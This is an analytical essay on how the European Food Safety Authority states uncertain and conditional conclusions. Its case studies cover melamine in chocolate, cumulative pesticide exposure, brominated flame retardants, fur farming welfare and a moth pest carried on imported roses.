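EFSA's figure of 2.7 is far below the lower end of the interval analysis, even though both use 2,563 mg/kg for the contamination. This is mainly because the interval analysis is for a one-year-old who weighs between 5.5 and 6.5 kg, while EFSA's child weighs 20 kg. Changing the weight from 20 to 6.5 kg multiplies the exposure by 3.1. The interval analysis also assumes at least 0.05 kg of chocolate a day, which multiplies it by 1.2, and at least 28% milk powder, which multiplies it by 1.12. Together these changes turn 2.7 into 11. Most of the increase from 11 to 66 comes from doubling the amount of chocolate and raising the contamination to 6,100 mg/kg.

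The Commission had asked about the worst case, but EFSA assumed a 20 kg child, and a lighter child who ate the same amount would get a higher dose per kg of body weight. EFSA disclosed the 20 kg assumption, but someone who read only its conclusion about "children" would not have known that it might not hold for toddlers.

Benford and colleagues also estimated how many children would exceed the TDI, using a type of Monte Carlo simulation that separates the differences between children from the uncertainty about them. Among one-year-olds who eat contaminated Chinese chocolate, they estimated a 95% probability that between 0.4% and 5.5% exceed the TDI. This is compatible with a worst case of 14 to 30 times the TDI, because that figure concerns only the most exposed child.

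None of these calculations includes the probability that such chocolate was on sale in Europe. A "95% probability of 14 to 30 times the TDI" is conditional on the same scenario as EFSA's single figure, although it seems much more complete. In their summary of the results, Benford and colleagues say that the range from expert judgement should be accompanied by EFSA's original caveat. They do not repeat this for the Monte Carlo result, where readers are probably more likely to forget the caveat.

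### The headlines

In its press release of 25 September, EFSA called the scenarios theoretical but said only at the end of the main text that nobody knew whether they could occur in Europe. It also said that adults would not exceed the TDI "even in worst case scenarios", which contradicts the 120% in the statement.

FoodNavigator's headline the same day, *Kids could eat three time melamine TDI, warns EFSA*, left out the condition. But the article presents the result as a worst case and quotes an EFSA spokeswoman, who called the work a theoretical exercise and said that it did not use data on the presence of such products in Europe. The blogger Nogger (2008) also left the condition out of a headline, *EU children could consume three times legal melamine limit*, and mistook the TDI for a legal limit.

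The word "could" makes this kind of headline ambiguous. It might mean that children would exceed the TDI if contaminated chocolate were on sale, or that contaminated chocolate is on sale and some children eat enough of it to exceed the TDI. EFSA meant the first, but a parent might well have understood the second. "Three times the TDI" may also have sounded more dangerous than it was. Gossner and colleagues estimate that Chinese infants who drank the most affected brand took in 8.6 to 23.4 mg/kg a day, at least six times as much as the child in EFSA's chocolate calculation.

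A day later, eFeedLink's *EU to ban all Chinese milk products for children* (2008) described EFSA's work as a test that had revealed a risk to children, as if EFSA had analysed food in a laboratory. The trade publication RAJ Devices gave its report on the same advice a reassuring title, *No immediate danger for EU citizens from Chinese melamine, says EFSA*, but EFSA had not said that children were in no immediate danger either. EFSA had declined to say how likely its scenario was, whereas the alarming reports assumed it was happening and the reassuring one assumed it was not.

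The most accurate of these headlines, *EFSA Concludes that Risk from Foods Tainted with Melamine Cannot be Ruled Out* (Carvajal, 2008), appeared on a blog about US food and drug law. Carvajal quoted the condition and predicted that governments and companies would probably increase their checks anyway.

### What the Commission did

The Commission acted without waiting for evidence that the scenario was occurring. On 25 September it announced a ban on Chinese baby food containing milk, and tests for other products with a certain proportion of milk powder, as DW's *Baby Food Ban* (2008) reported. The legal text followed the next day.

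The *Commission Decision of 26 September 2008* justifies the ban on the grounds that some baby foods might have escaped systematic border checks and that babies may eat nothing else. The European Commission said it had no information that any such products were being imported. The ban had little to do with EFSA's scenario, which was about biscuits and chocolate.

For biscuits and chocolate, the Commission did rely on EFSA. It repeated EFSA's conclusion that children in the worst case could exceed the TDI, but did not mention that nobody knew whether the worst case occurred. It ordered member states to test every consignment of Chinese products that contained more than 15% milk products, or whose milk content they could not establish. Member states also had to destroy any product with more than 2.5 mg of melamine per kg and check products already on the market. According to The Herald, a Commission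 spokeswoman told reporters that the stricter controls of the previous week had found no tainted imports and that the measures were a precaution.

So the Commission treated the scenario as possible but unconfirmed. If it had been convinced that Chinese chocolate was poisoning children, it would presumably have banned the chocolate too. Instead, it let products in once they had passed a test. The tests could reveal whether contaminated food was arriving and also kept that food away from children.

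This meant that the Commission did not need the probability that EFSA could not give, or the right TDI. If chocolate contained 2.5 mg/kg of melamine, a 20 kg child would have to eat 4 kg of it a day to reach the old TDI and 1.6 kg to reach the new one. The Commission made the importers pay for the tests.

Under the 15% threshold, however, chocolate made with 15% of the worst milk powder could have entered the EU without a test. It would have contained 384 mg of melamine per kg, and the child in EFSA's calculation would have reached 161% of the TDI. The Commission abolished the threshold on 14 October, but for a practical reason. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 14 October 2008* explains that member states were finding it hard to establish how much milk a product contained. From then on, member states had to test all Chinese foods and animal feeds containing milk products.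 The decision also explains that the Commission chose 2.5 mg/kg to distinguish deliberate adulteration from the traces that packaging and pesticides leave in food.

By then, part of EFSA's condition had turned out to be true, because contaminated food had reached European shops. ConfectioneryNews' *Commission tightens rules on Chinese products further* (2008) reported that UK tests had detected melamine in White Rabbit sweets from Chinese suppliers sold in supermarkets, and that sellers in France had recalled the same sweets and some koala-shaped biscuits because of high melamine levels. These findings don't show that any child took in as much melamine as in EFSA's scenario, since intake also depends on how contaminated the food was and how much of it the child ate.

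Once contamination data were available, the French food safety agency ANSES could replace the scenario with a follow-up assessment that combined these data with a national survey of what people eat. It still had to assume that eating habits vary at least as much in the national survey as among people who regularly buy Asian products. Its reason was that eating sweets, crisps and biscuits is not limited to any particular group of consumers.

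## A 2022 pesticide assessment that asked about all uncertainties at once

In 2022, EFSA experts studied whether pesticide residues in women's food could cause malformations of the head and face (craniofacial alterations) in their unborn children. They found 41 sources of uncertainty. The melamine experts had put their largest uncertainty into a scenario, but the pesticide experts tried to account for the combined effect of all 41 in a probability.

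Regulators usually estimate the risk from pesticide residues one substance at a time. According to EFSA's question-and-answer page *Cumulative risk assessment of pesticides*, the reason to assess them together is that a number of pesticides have similar effects and could do more harm in combination.

### Margins of exposure

The margin of exposure for one pesticide is a dose that did no visible harm to animals divided by the dose a person takes in, so a larger margin is safer. If the animal dose is 10 mg per kg of body weight and a woman takes in 0.05 mg per kg, her margin is 200.

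For several pesticides, EFSA calculates a combined margin, known as the MOET (total margin of exposure). It divides the intake E of each pesticide by that pesticide's harmless dose N, adds up the fractions and takes the reciprocal:

MOET = 1 / (E₁/N₁ + E₂/N₂ + …)

If the same woman also takes in 1/300 of the harmless dose of a second pesticide, the sum is 1/200 + 1/300 = 1/120, and her MOET is 120.

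A single exposure in early pregnancy may be enough to cause these malformations, so EFSA's experts calculated intake for individual days. They used the 99.9th percentile, the intake that women exceed on only one day in 1,000. In 2018 the member states had agreed to consider action if the MOET at this percentile was below 100, which matches the default safety factor. A MOET below 100 does not automatically mean there is a risk, as *Chemical Food Safety in Europe Under the Spotlight*, a review of the EU's rules, points out. Because the malformations are severe and irreversible, the experts also compared the MOET with 500, by analogy with an extra safety factor of 5 that regulators use when approving pesticides.

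### What the "if" means

In *Retrospective cumulative dietary risk assessment of craniofacial alterations by residues of pesticides*, Anagnostopoulos, Anastassiadou and colleagues (2022) wanted to know how probable a MOET below 100 or 500 would be if all the uncertainties "could be quantified and included in the calculation". They reworded the question for the experts, asking them to suppose that the uncertainties were "fully resolved (e.g. by obtaining perfect information on the issues involved)" and to give their probability that the MOET would then be below the threshold.

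The second wording makes the question well-defined, because perfect information would settle a bet on it. It also sounds like a condition, but it does not assume anything about what the information would reveal. Call the finding R and a MOET below the threshold H. The experts have to consider every possible finding r and weight it by its probability:

P(H) = sum over all r of P(H|R = r) × P(R = r)

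A conditional conclusion would give P(H|R = r) for one chosen r. In the invented mould toxin example, "if the new drying method makes no difference" is such a condition because it assumes a result. The pesticide question is more like "if a laboratory tested the grain", which leaves the result open, so its answer is not conditional in the sense of EFSA's rule.

### From the model to the final judgement

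The experts screened 85 pesticides and some of their breakdown products. They found 39 substances that might cause skeletal malformations, such as a cleft palate, and 41 that might cause malformations of the brain and soft tissue, with many in both groups. They then combined residue measurements from 2017–2019 with food surveys of women aged 18 to 45 in 14 countries. For each country, a computer drew 100,000 days from the survey and assigned residues from randomly chosen samples to the food the women had eaten. It repeated this 100 times with resampled data to show how much the result depended on which people and foods were in the data.

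For skeletal malformations, the median estimate of the MOET was 73.5 in Ireland, 107 in Germany and 298 in Latvia. Folpet, a fungicide that growers use on wine grapes, accounted for most of the high exposures in most countries. In Ireland, 94% came from folpet in wine and spirits.

Twelve experts, six on exposure and six on toxicology, then judged by what factor the German MOET would change if they had perfect information about each uncertainty on the list. They considered only Germany at this stage because repeating the exercise for every country would have tired them and made their judgements worse. Each group then used a formal elicitation procedure to combine its uncertainties into one distribution. The toxicologists' factor had a median of 1.31 and a 90% probability of being between 0.86 and 1.94. The exposure experts' factor had a median of 1.5 and a range of 0.85 to 2.30.

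Both groups therefore thought that the model probably exaggerated the danger. On the exposure side, the main reason was that the surveys covered women in general, who probably drink more wine than women in early pregnancy. Also, about 39% of the high German exposures came from "wine grapes" that the survey did not record as wine. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues suspect that someone mistranslated *Weintraube*, so that the model gave table grapes the residues of wine grapes. Other uncertainties, such as the foods that the model left out, may have made it understate the danger.

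The team then multiplied the model's estimates by random values from both distributions. This raised the German median from 107 to 208 and gave a 4.8% probability that the MOET was below 100. The calculation assumed that the two groups' uncertainties were independent. To test this assumption, the team repeated the calculation with correlations from −1 to +1, which gave probabilities from 0% to 12%. The experts thought any correlation would be weak, between −0.25 and +0.25, which narrows the range to 3.1–6.6%.

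They had left until the end a large uncertainty about whether each substance causes the malformations. The toxicologists put the probability that folpet causes skeletal malformations at 40–70%. A factor cannot express this doubt well, since folpet either contributes to the risk or does not, and the MOET is much higher if it does not. The experts therefore took this uncertainty into account in a final judgement, together with correlations and differences between countries. To help them, the team calculated how the probabilities would change if the whole distribution moved up or down by various factors.

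These are the results for skeletal malformations in six of the 14 countries. "Calculated" means after the two factors but before the final judgement:

| Country | Median MOET from the model | Below 100, calculated | Below 100, final | Below 500, calculated | Below 500, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 73.5 | 23% | 0–10% | 100% | 33–66% |
| Germany | 107 | 4.8% | 0–7% | 99% | 66–95% |
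| Czechia | 119 | 3.2% | 0–3% | 97% | 33–66% |
| Sweden | 134 | 1.6% | 0–1% | 94% | 20–50% |
| Romania | 288 | 0.0% | 0–1% | 41% | 50–90% |
| Finland | 294 | 0.0% | 0–1% | 37% | 33–66% |

For malformations of the brain and soft tissue, the experts judged the probability of a MOET below 100 to be practically zero everywhere. The highest probability range they gave for a MOET below 500 was 5–33%, for Germany.

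Judgement changed the Irish result most. The model's 95% confidence interval for Ireland's MOET was 50.9 to 106. If the model's estimates are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the model alone gives a probability of about 95% that the MOET was below 100. The two factors reduced this probability to 23%, and the final judgement reduced it to 0–10%. EFSA could therefore report 90–100% certainty that Ireland was on the safe side of the threshold.

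The final judgement sometimes made the result less reassuring. In Romania it raised the probability of a MOET below 500, probably because of mancozeb, another fungicide. Heating food can turn mancozeb into a different harmful substance, but the main calculation ignored this conversion. When the team assumed that all the mancozeb was converted, the Romanian MOET fell from 288 to 128.

The experts needed 56 final probabilities, one for each combination of two kinds of malformation, two thresholds and 14 countries. They elicited only seven as a group. One expert drafted the other 49 by the same reasoning, and the remaining 11 experts commented on the drafts.

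### What stayed outside

The experts' probability did not account for two of the 41 uncertainties. The experts had wanted to measure the margin from a cautious estimate of the dose that causes malformations in an extra 5% of fetuses. They tried and failed to work out this dose for the most important pesticides, so they could not say by what factor using the harmless doses instead would change the MOET. They therefore redefined "perfect information" to refer to the harmless doses, which narrowed the question so that the uncertainty no longer affected the answer.

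Although the experts could not quantify this uncertainty, they did estimate how harmful the "harmless" doses are. They agreed that, on average, these doses cause malformations in an extra 0–1% of fetuses, with a median of 0.5%, and concluded that their assessment was more cautious than EFSA's earlier ones.

The other question left out was whether the usual factor of 100 is large enough for this kind of malformation. Officials had accepted that factor when they set the threshold, and the experts knew of no evidence against it.

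Anagnostopoulos and colleagues explain both omissions in the body of the report. But in the summary they describe the result as "taking account of all uncertainties identified by the experts", which is not quite true. They do give the 0–1% estimate there and tell readers to interpret the probabilities with that in mind, but they don't mention that the experts could not quantify something.

In its introduction, the assessment also excludes other chemicals and any pesticides that reach the body by routes other than food and drink. These exclusions limit the question without making the answer conditional, but excluding alcohol is awkward because most of the pesticide exposure that matters for skeletal malformations comes from wine, and alcohol can itself cause craniofacial malformations. The experts left the combination of folpet and alcohol out of scope and recommended research on it. A high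 certainty that the MOET is above 100 therefore does not mean that heavy drinking in pregnancy is safe.

The probability did account for some things that the model left out. After the experts chose their 85 pesticides, a new EFSA screening method identified 53 others that might matter. The experts looked up what was known about these and allowed for them in the toxicology factor.

### Whether to ask for such a judgement

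The main argument for the comprehensive question is that it gives officials an answer they can use. The final probabilities cover 39 uncertainties. If the experts had instead made an assumption about each one, their probability would have been conditional on all 39 assumptions being true. Even if officials could be 95% sure of each assumption, the 5% chances of error would add up to more than 100%, so the conditional probability would put no limit on the probability that officials want.

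Conditional figures can also mislead when their assumptions are poor. The model's result for Ireland was in effect conditional on pregnant women drinking as much as other women and on every listed pesticide causing malformations, and the experts had good reason to doubt both assumptions.

However, a single probability can hide what the answer depends on. When the team removed alcoholic drinks from the Irish calculation, the MOET rose from 73.5 to 576. So whether the true figure is above 500 depends largely on whether folpet causes skeletal malformations and how much women drink in early pregnancy. An official who reads "33–66%" does not learn this. The experts had already judged how probable it was that folpet causes the effect, so they could have published separate probabilities with and without folpet next to the overall figure. These would have shown how much a better toxicity study could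 change the answer.

The question is also very hard to answer, and some of the published ranges understate how hard. For a MOET below 500 in Finland, the experts' probabilities ranged from 10% to 90%. They published 33–66% because it matched the term "about as likely as not", which they thought conveyed their view well. For eight other countries, including Ireland, they made the range narrower than their data suggested for "pragmatic risk communication". They disclose this in the results section but not in the summary.

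A range of 33–66% might have been defensible for Ireland on other grounds. The experts thought the MOET distribution should move up by a factor of between 1.5 and 10, and the probability of a MOET below 500 falls from about 99% to about 1% across that range. Someone unsure which factor is right should average the probabilities. The average is 56% if the five factors the team tabulated in this range are equally probable and the two groups' uncertainties are independent. But the experts did not give this as their reason, and under EFSA's rules, assessors should widen a range until it covers their doubts. A panel that has undertaken to include every uncertainty may be tempted to narrow the range instead, because 10–90% looks like a failure to answer.

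The conclusions about the threshold of 100 are much stronger. The top of the German range, 7%, is roughly what the calculation gives if every listed pesticide causes malformations, and the MOET would only be higher if some do not. The Irish result depends more on judgement. Without the final upward shift, the probability of a MOET below 100 would have stayed between about 20% and 25%, so officials who rely on the published 0–10% are trusting the experts' view of folpet and of drinking in early pregnancy.

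## The 2026 flame retardant opinion, where most substances got no risk conclusion

The pesticide experts included 39 of their 41 uncertainties in a probability. An EFSA opinion of 27 July 2026 covers 27 chemicals that scientists have studied much less, and its experts reached no conclusion about the risk from food for 24 of them.

The chemicals are brominated flame retardants, which manufacturers add to foam, plastics and textiles so that these catch fire less easily. Some of the chemicals end up in food. In 2012 EFSA could not assess the risk from any of the 27, and the European Commission later asked it to reassess them with newer data. In *Update of the risk assessment on emerging and novel brominated flame retardants*, Knutsen, Åkesson and colleagues (2026) were able to assess the risk from three. The colleagues include Diane Benford and Andy Hart, who were first authors on EFSA's guidance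 on analysing and on communicating uncertainty, so people who knew the guidance well were applying it to poor data.

### What the panel lacked

To calculate a margin of exposure, the panel needs a reference point, which is a dose from animal studies at or near which harm begins. It also needs an estimate of how much of the chemical people eat. For most of the 27 it had neither:

| Reference point | Estimate of exposure from food | Number of chemicals |
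|---|---|---|
| Yes | Limited, from published studies | 3 |
| Yes | No | 3 |
| No | Yes, from data that countries sent to EFSA | 2 |
| No | Limited | 4 |
| No | No | 15 |

Two of the chemicals with a reference point but no exposure estimate, TDBPP and DBNPG, damage genetic material and cause cancer in rats and mice. The panel found no information on how much of them Europeans eat. It found no toxicity studies for another chemical, HCTBPH.

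Countries had sent EFSA 2,833 measurements from food, but these covered only eight of the chemicals. Twenty-one were for BEH-TEBP, one of the three chemicals that got a risk conclusion. The laboratory could not measure the chemical in any of those samples, so the panel relied on exposure estimates that other researchers had published for the UK and Norway.

### A required margin of 1,500

BEH-TEBP is used in flame retardants for furniture foam, usually together with a related chemical, EH-TBB. The panel took its reference point from experiments in which pregnant and nursing rats received a mixture of the two. The mixture affected behaviour and bones at the only dose tested, about 1 mg of BEH-TEBP and 2 mg of EH-TBB per kg of body weight a day.

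Nobody knows which chemical caused the effects in the rats. The panel suspected EH-TBB, because the body absorbs it better, but it assessed each chemical as if that chemical had caused all the effects. The panel did not have to make its conclusion conditional on this assumption, because the assumption can hardly make BEH-TEBP look safer than it is, unless EH-TBB protected the rats from BEH-TEBP's effects.

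Knutsen and colleagues then decided how large the margin had to be. They multiplied the usual factor of 100 by 3 because the rats had shown effects at the reference point, so a harmless dose would be lower. They multiplied again by 5 because the studies were inconsistent, most had tested mixtures, and some were available only as summaries. The required margin was therefore 1,500.

They put the actual margin at around a million, which fits an exposure of about 1 nanogram (ng) per kg a day, since 1 mg is a million ng. But the highest UK estimate they cite is 20 ng per kg, which gives a margin of 50,000. The conclusion still holds, because 50,000 is 33 times the required margin. Even if the panel had set each of the two extra factors to 10, the highest value in the guidelines it cites, the required margin would have been only 10,000.

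The panel was 90–99% certain that a margin of 1,500 is large enough, and 95–99% certain that Europeans' current exposure raises no concern. It was more certain of the second statement because the actual margin is much larger than 1,500. For the same reason, it could include in the second probability its doubts about whether the UK and Norway represent the rest of Europe. These doubts are large, but exposure elsewhere would have to be dozens of times higher to change the conclusion. A conditional conclusion would have begun "if other Europeans eat no more BEH-TEBP than people in the UK and Norway", and officials would have had to judge whether that was true.

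### The effects that the 95–99% leaves out

The 95–99% applies only to "non-neoplastic" effects, meaning effects other than tumours. The panel found no studies on whether BEH-TEBP causes cancer, and could not determine whether it is genotoxic. In one laboratory test, a high concentration damaged chromosomes. Animal tests of bone marrow did not confirm this, but the panel could not verify that the chemical had reached the marrow. The panel also had access only to summaries of the companies' data.

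For chemicals that may damage DNA, EFSA considers harm improbable if people take in less than 2.5 ng per kg a day. High consumers in the UK take in an estimated 5.3 to 20 ng, which is above this threshold, so the panel asked for more data on genotoxicity.

The panel excluded tumours, so its answer does not depend on any assumption about cancer, but it covers less than most readers want to know. The panel gives a probability that the exposure is no concern for effects other than tumours (N). A consumer wants the probability that N is true and that the exposure is also no concern for tumours (T). This joint probability is at most P(N) and at least P(N) + P(T) − 1. If P(N) is 95%, someone who is 90% sure of T can be at least 85% sure that the exposure is no concern at all. Someone who can say nothing about T can only place that probability between 0% and 95%.

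The panel could have expressed the same judgement, with the same probability, as a conditional conclusion: if BEH-TEBP does not cause tumours, it is 95–99% certain that the exposure is no concern. This assumes that learning whether it causes tumours would not change the panel's view of the other effects. Readers would see more easily from the "if" that the conclusion does not cover tumours, because "non-neoplastic" is a technical term and easy to skip.

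In the abstract, Knutsen and colleagues write that dietary exposure to BEH-TEBP, EH-TBB and DBDPE "does not raise a health concern", without restricting this to effects other than tumours. In the next sentence, they put their certainty at 90% or higher for most conclusions. They also write that the panel could not conclude on the genotoxicity of "the remaining BFRs", but leave readers to work out that these include BEH-TEBP and EH-TBB.

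In the body of the opinion, the panel rates the uncertainty about the genotoxicity of BEH-TEBP as "high impact". EFSA bans describing the size of an uncertainty that stays outside the probability, so strictly the panel should not have used this label. But the label probably helps readers more than saying nothing would.

### Why DBDPE got a lower probability

Companies have registered DBDPE for use in Europe at 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year, far more than BEH-TEBP. It is also the chemical with the least certain of the three conclusions:

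| | BEH-TEBP | EH-TBB | DBDPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference point (ng per kg a day) | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,070 |
| Highest exposure estimate from food in Europe (ng per kg a day) | 20 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Margin at that exposure | 50,000 | 1.7 million | 710 |
| Required margin | 1,500 | 1,500 | 300 |
| Certainty of no concern | 95–99% | 90–99% | 66–90% |
| Does the conclusion exclude tumours? | Yes | Yes | No |

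The reference point for the substance comes from a study in which mice given DBDPE ran more on their wheels. In most studies that followed official test guidelines, rats showed no effects at doses nearly a million times higher, so the true margin may be much larger than 710. But the exposure estimate is from the UK alone, and the margin would fall below 300 if exposure elsewhere in Europe were only 2.4 times higher.

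The panel set the required margin by multiplying the usual 100 by 3 for gaps in the evidence, mainly the lack of long-term studies. The World Health Organization recommends a factor of 3 or 5 for minor gaps and 10 for major ones. DBDPE would still have passed with a factor of 5, but with 10 the required margin would have been 1,000 and it would have failed. The 66–90% for DBDPE therefore depends on the panel's view that the gaps are minor, whereas the conclusion on BEH-TEBP would hold even if they were major.

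Following EFSA's communication guidance, the panel reports how certain it is of the more probable outcome. It is "66–90% certain" that exposure to DBDPE does not raise a concern, which implies a 10–34% probability that the exposure does.

The 95–99% for BEH-TEBP does not cover cancer, so the percentages alone do not show that it is safer than DBDPE. The panel did not exclude tumours from its conclusion on DBDPE, because it was more than 95% certain that DBDPE is not genotoxic. This wording goes a little further than the panel's reasoning, since nobody has done a cancer study on DBDPE either, and the panel had judged a margin of 300 to be sufficient only for non-neoplastic effects.

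### Genotoxic by default

Assessors can also deal with missing evidence by agreeing in advance on what to conclude without it. DBE-DBCH caused mutations in mouse cells but not in bacteria, and it did not break chromosomes in hamster cells. Nobody has tested it for genotoxicity in live animals. The panel concluded with more than 95% certainty that it is genotoxic "in the absence of conclusive negative results" from animals.

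The evidence on TBNPA is stronger. It caused mutations in bacteria and mouse cells, damaged chromosomes in human blood cells, and closely resembles DBNPG, which causes cancer. Two animal tests were negative, but one did not show that the chemical had reached the bone marrow. The panel was 95–99% certain that TBNPA is both genotoxic and carcinogenic, although it found no cancer study of TBNPA alone.

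A conditional conclusion would have been "if DBE-DBCH acts in animals as it does in mouse cells, it is genotoxic", and officials could have asked how probable that is. A default removes the "if", which is a reasonable precaution but makes the 95% hard to interpret. The panel can easily be 95% certain that DBE-DBCH meets EFSA's criteria for being treated as genotoxic, because it knows that there is a positive result and no animal test. But 95% seems high for the claim that DBE-DBCH damages the genes of living animals, given its mixed results. Readers will probably think "genotoxic" means damage in living animals, and the panel could have prevented this by defining the word next to the figure.

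The default also requires a positive test. There are no experimental data on the genotoxicity of EH-TBB, so the panel reached no conclusion about it. The only known difference between EH-TBB and DBE-DBCH in this respect is that DBE-DBCH has been tested, so the lack of a conclusion is not evidence that EH-TBB is safer.

### Whether "no conclusion" wastes information

For 11 of the 27 chemicals, the panel had little or no information on either toxicity or exposure, so it had no useful information to leave out. It had more information on some of the others and reported part of it. It reached conclusions on the genotoxicity of seven chemicals whose risk it could not assess, and it used what it knew to recommend which chemicals scientists should study first.

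The panel also gave officials an indication about BTBPE, which has exposure data but no reference point. Its highest exposure estimate from the countries' data was 0.33 ng per kg a day, well below the threshold of 2.5 ng for chemicals that may damage DNA. The panel took this as a sign of a low probability of harm, but warned that the exposure estimates were uncertain. It also cites a UK study that put the exposure of high consumers at 7.1 to 27 ng, above the threshold. The UK researchers collected food samples in 2020 and 2021 and found that levels had risen since 2015, whereas 89% of the countries' measurements date from 2014 to 2016. The reassurance therefore depends on the older data being a better guide to what Europeans eat now, and the panel should have stated this condition next to it.

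The highest estimate for HBB was 0.67 ng per kg, also below the threshold of 2.5, but the panel declined to use the threshold because HBB can build up in the body. The same reason seems to apply to BTBPE, which the EU lists as very bioaccumulative.

The panel could have told officials how high HBB's reference point would need to be. To keep a margin of 1,500 at an exposure of 0.67 ng, it would need to be at least about 1,000 ng per kg. Toxicologists could use that threshold to choose which doses to test. The lowest reference point in the opinion, for DBDPE, is 1,070 ng per kg. This does not show that HBB is safe, because its reference point could be lower and a chemical with so few studies might need a larger margin.

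Assessors can do the same for a chemical with a reference point but no exposure data. TDBP-TAZTO affected the behaviour of rodents at 5 mg per kg a day. If the required margin is 1,500, people could take in about 3,300 ng per kg a day before such effects became a concern. That is more than 100 times the highest UK exposure estimate for BTBPE, so even a crude survey of food would probably show whether exposure to TDBP-TAZTO is a concern, at least for effects other than tumours.

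Someone could quote these conditional conclusions without the condition. That risk seems worth taking where a measurement could soon replace the assumption. But for a chemical like HCTBPH, where both numbers are missing, such a calculation would only leave officials with an invented figure.

### "Unknown" in an opinion on fur farming

EFSA's animal welfare experts divided up their question, so an inconclusive answer to one part did not leave the rest unanswered. In *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* (Nielsen, Álvarez and colleagues, 2025), they considered the main welfare problems of animals kept for fur, and asked whether farmers could prevent or substantially mitigate each one in their current cages. The Commission wanted to know because a citizens' initiative had called for an end to fur farming.

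It is "unknown" whether farmers can prevent lameness and similar disorders in Arctic foxes kept in these cages. Nielsen and colleagues call for research on breeding against bent feet and on controlling the animals' weight, but already conclude that veterinary care would reduce the impact on affected foxes. They also conclude that farmers cannot prevent the stress of handling mink, because some handling is essential, and leave open only whether farmers could reduce it substantially.

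For raccoon dogs the answer on lameness is also "unknown", yet Nielsen and colleagues add that measures proposed for foxes can "likely" be applied to raccoon dogs. On EFSA's scale "likely" means 66–90%, so the experts may have known enough to give a rough probability. The question itself may have been an obstacle, because the Commission had not defined "substantial mitigation". The experts took it to mean that measures "markedly reduce" a problem, but no study could settle whether a reduction is marked without a definition of how large it has to be.

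The gaps may not matter much to the Commission in this case. Nielsen and colleagues found that the cages restrict movement in all five species, and that farmers can neither prevent this nor substantially mitigate it without changing the system. If that is reason enough to phase out the cages, officials can decide without the missing information on bent feet.

### What readers make of an inconclusive result

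EFSA has little evidence on how people understand results like these. Its 2019 communication guidance lists eight ways an assessment can express uncertainty, from a plain conclusion to a full probability distribution. The inconclusive assessment is one of the two ways for which Hart and colleagues found no examples in the papers they reviewed.

EFSA had also run a focus group study in 2016 and an online survey in several languages in 2017, but these tested messages for only four of the eight. Hart and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in how EFSA designed and ran them. Where evidence was lacking, they relied on their own judgement. They called for experiments, with both officials and the public, on whether different wordings lead people to different decisions.

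The risk researchers Lofstedt and Bouder (2017) called for such tests in *Evidence based uncertainty analysis*, while EFSA was still drafting its rules on uncertainty analysis. They argued that regulators should test every message on its audience beforehand and evaluate it afterwards, and complained that European agencies usually do neither. They welcomed EFSA's plan to fund research on its messages, but worried that after more than ten years of work on uncertainty the agency would find it hard to change course if the results were bad.

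They had some reason to expect bad results. In surveys they cite by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic, many people said they would rather just be told whether a substance is safe. Some respondents took uncertainty as a sign that the agency was incompetent or dishonest. When scientists disagreed about an environmental health issue, 65% said they would assume the worst case was true. If people treat an inconclusive result the same way, they will read "we cannot conclude" about a flame retardant as a warning.

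EFSA's Scientific Committee told critics of its draft that the remedy was better assessment and communication, not less openness. But Lofstedt and Bouder were mainly asking EFSA to find out what readers understand. Surveys of the public also provide little evidence about the officials who use an opinion on flame retardants. These officials may make the opposite mistake and read "no conclusion" as "no problem found". EFSA could easily check this by giving some of them the abstract and asking whether the panel has ruled out that BEH-TEBP causes cancer.

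## The dispute over a moth in imported roses, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 EFSA's plant health panel estimated how many false codling moths escape from imported cut roses in the EU each year. Two years later a Dutch government office checked the calculation and concluded that one number in it was far too high. The panel replied in June 2026 and changed nothing. Both sides published their calculations, so outsiders can see which assumptions the result depends on and who chose them.

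The false codling moth lives in sub-Saharan Africa and Israel, and its larvae eat oranges, peppers, maize and many other plants. The *Report of a Pest Risk Analysis for Thaumatotibia leucotreta* (2013), from the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO), rated roses a minor pathway because Dutch inspectors had found larvae only 59 times in more than five years, despite the large volume of imports. Finds later increased, especially on roses from Kenya. Inspectors were checking only some of the consignments, and the European Commission needed to know whether that was still justified, so it asked EFSA whether roses are a "potential pathway" for introducing the moth.

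### From an infested rose to a mated female

Bragard, Baptista and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the probability of introduction of Thaumatotibia leucotreta*, follow the insect from the border to the rubbish bin. The EU imports about 4.4 billion roses a year from Africa and Israel. A computer model works out how many infested ones reach regions where the moth could survive. It then lets the eggs and larvae develop at the temperatures of a refrigerated truck, a living room and a waste bin, and counts the adults that emerge before waste treatment kills them. The panel did not know how long roses lie in the waste before treatment, so it ran the model for delays of 3, 7, 14 and 28 days:

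| | 3-day delay | 28-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| Adults escaping per year, median | 49,867 | 143,689 |
| 90% range | 5,298–234,393 | 21,126–401,458 |
| Mated females per year, median | 115 | 330 |
| 90% range | 12–538 | 49–923 |

The panel divided the number of adults by 435 to estimate the number of mated females. Dutch inspectors typically examine 400 roses from a consignment, and 41% of the moths they found were in a sample with at least one other moth. If shops sell roses in bunches of ten, 400 roses make 40 bunches, so a second moth in the sample has a 1 in 40 chance of being in the same bunch as the first. Two thirds of the moths are female and one third are male. The probability that a moth is a female with a male in her bunch is therefore 0.41 × 1/40 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 0.23% (one in 435).

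The model stops there, and the panel did not estimate how many mated females would start a population that establishes itself in a new area. The panel assumed that these females would easily find plants to lay eggs on, and concluded that roses are a pathway for introducing the moth.

### The assumptions the panel listed

The panel's own rules, in *Guidance on quantitative pest risk assessment* (Jeger, Bragard and colleagues, 2018), tell assessors to express uncertainties in numbers when possible and in words when not, and to explain how the uncertainties affect the assessment.

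The roses opinion has a short section on "aspects not quantified and assumptions", which mixes different kinds of entries. The panel did not assess roses for funerals separately, because it thought its scenarios covered them. It left out future changes in trade and climate, which only narrows the question. It assumed that moths would find host plants and that an infested stem carries one insect, although the second assumption may be wrong for varieties with several flowers on a stem. EFSA's general rules require panels to explain why they could not quantify an uncertainty, but the panel did not do this for any entry.

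Bragard and colleagues say that they do not know how often each waste delay occurs, and they report results for each, which is a proper way to treat an unquantified uncertainty. Their abstract also introduces the figures for mated females with "assuming that", but it does not mention that the model assumes every moth that reaches adulthood in a home compost heap escapes. That assumption appears in a table of model inputs, where the panel calls it conservative. For municipal composting, the panel's experts put the share that survives and escapes at 0.01% or less. Home compost probably accounts for most of the moths in the 3-day scenario, so the figure of 49,867 depends heavily on an assumption that few readers will notice.

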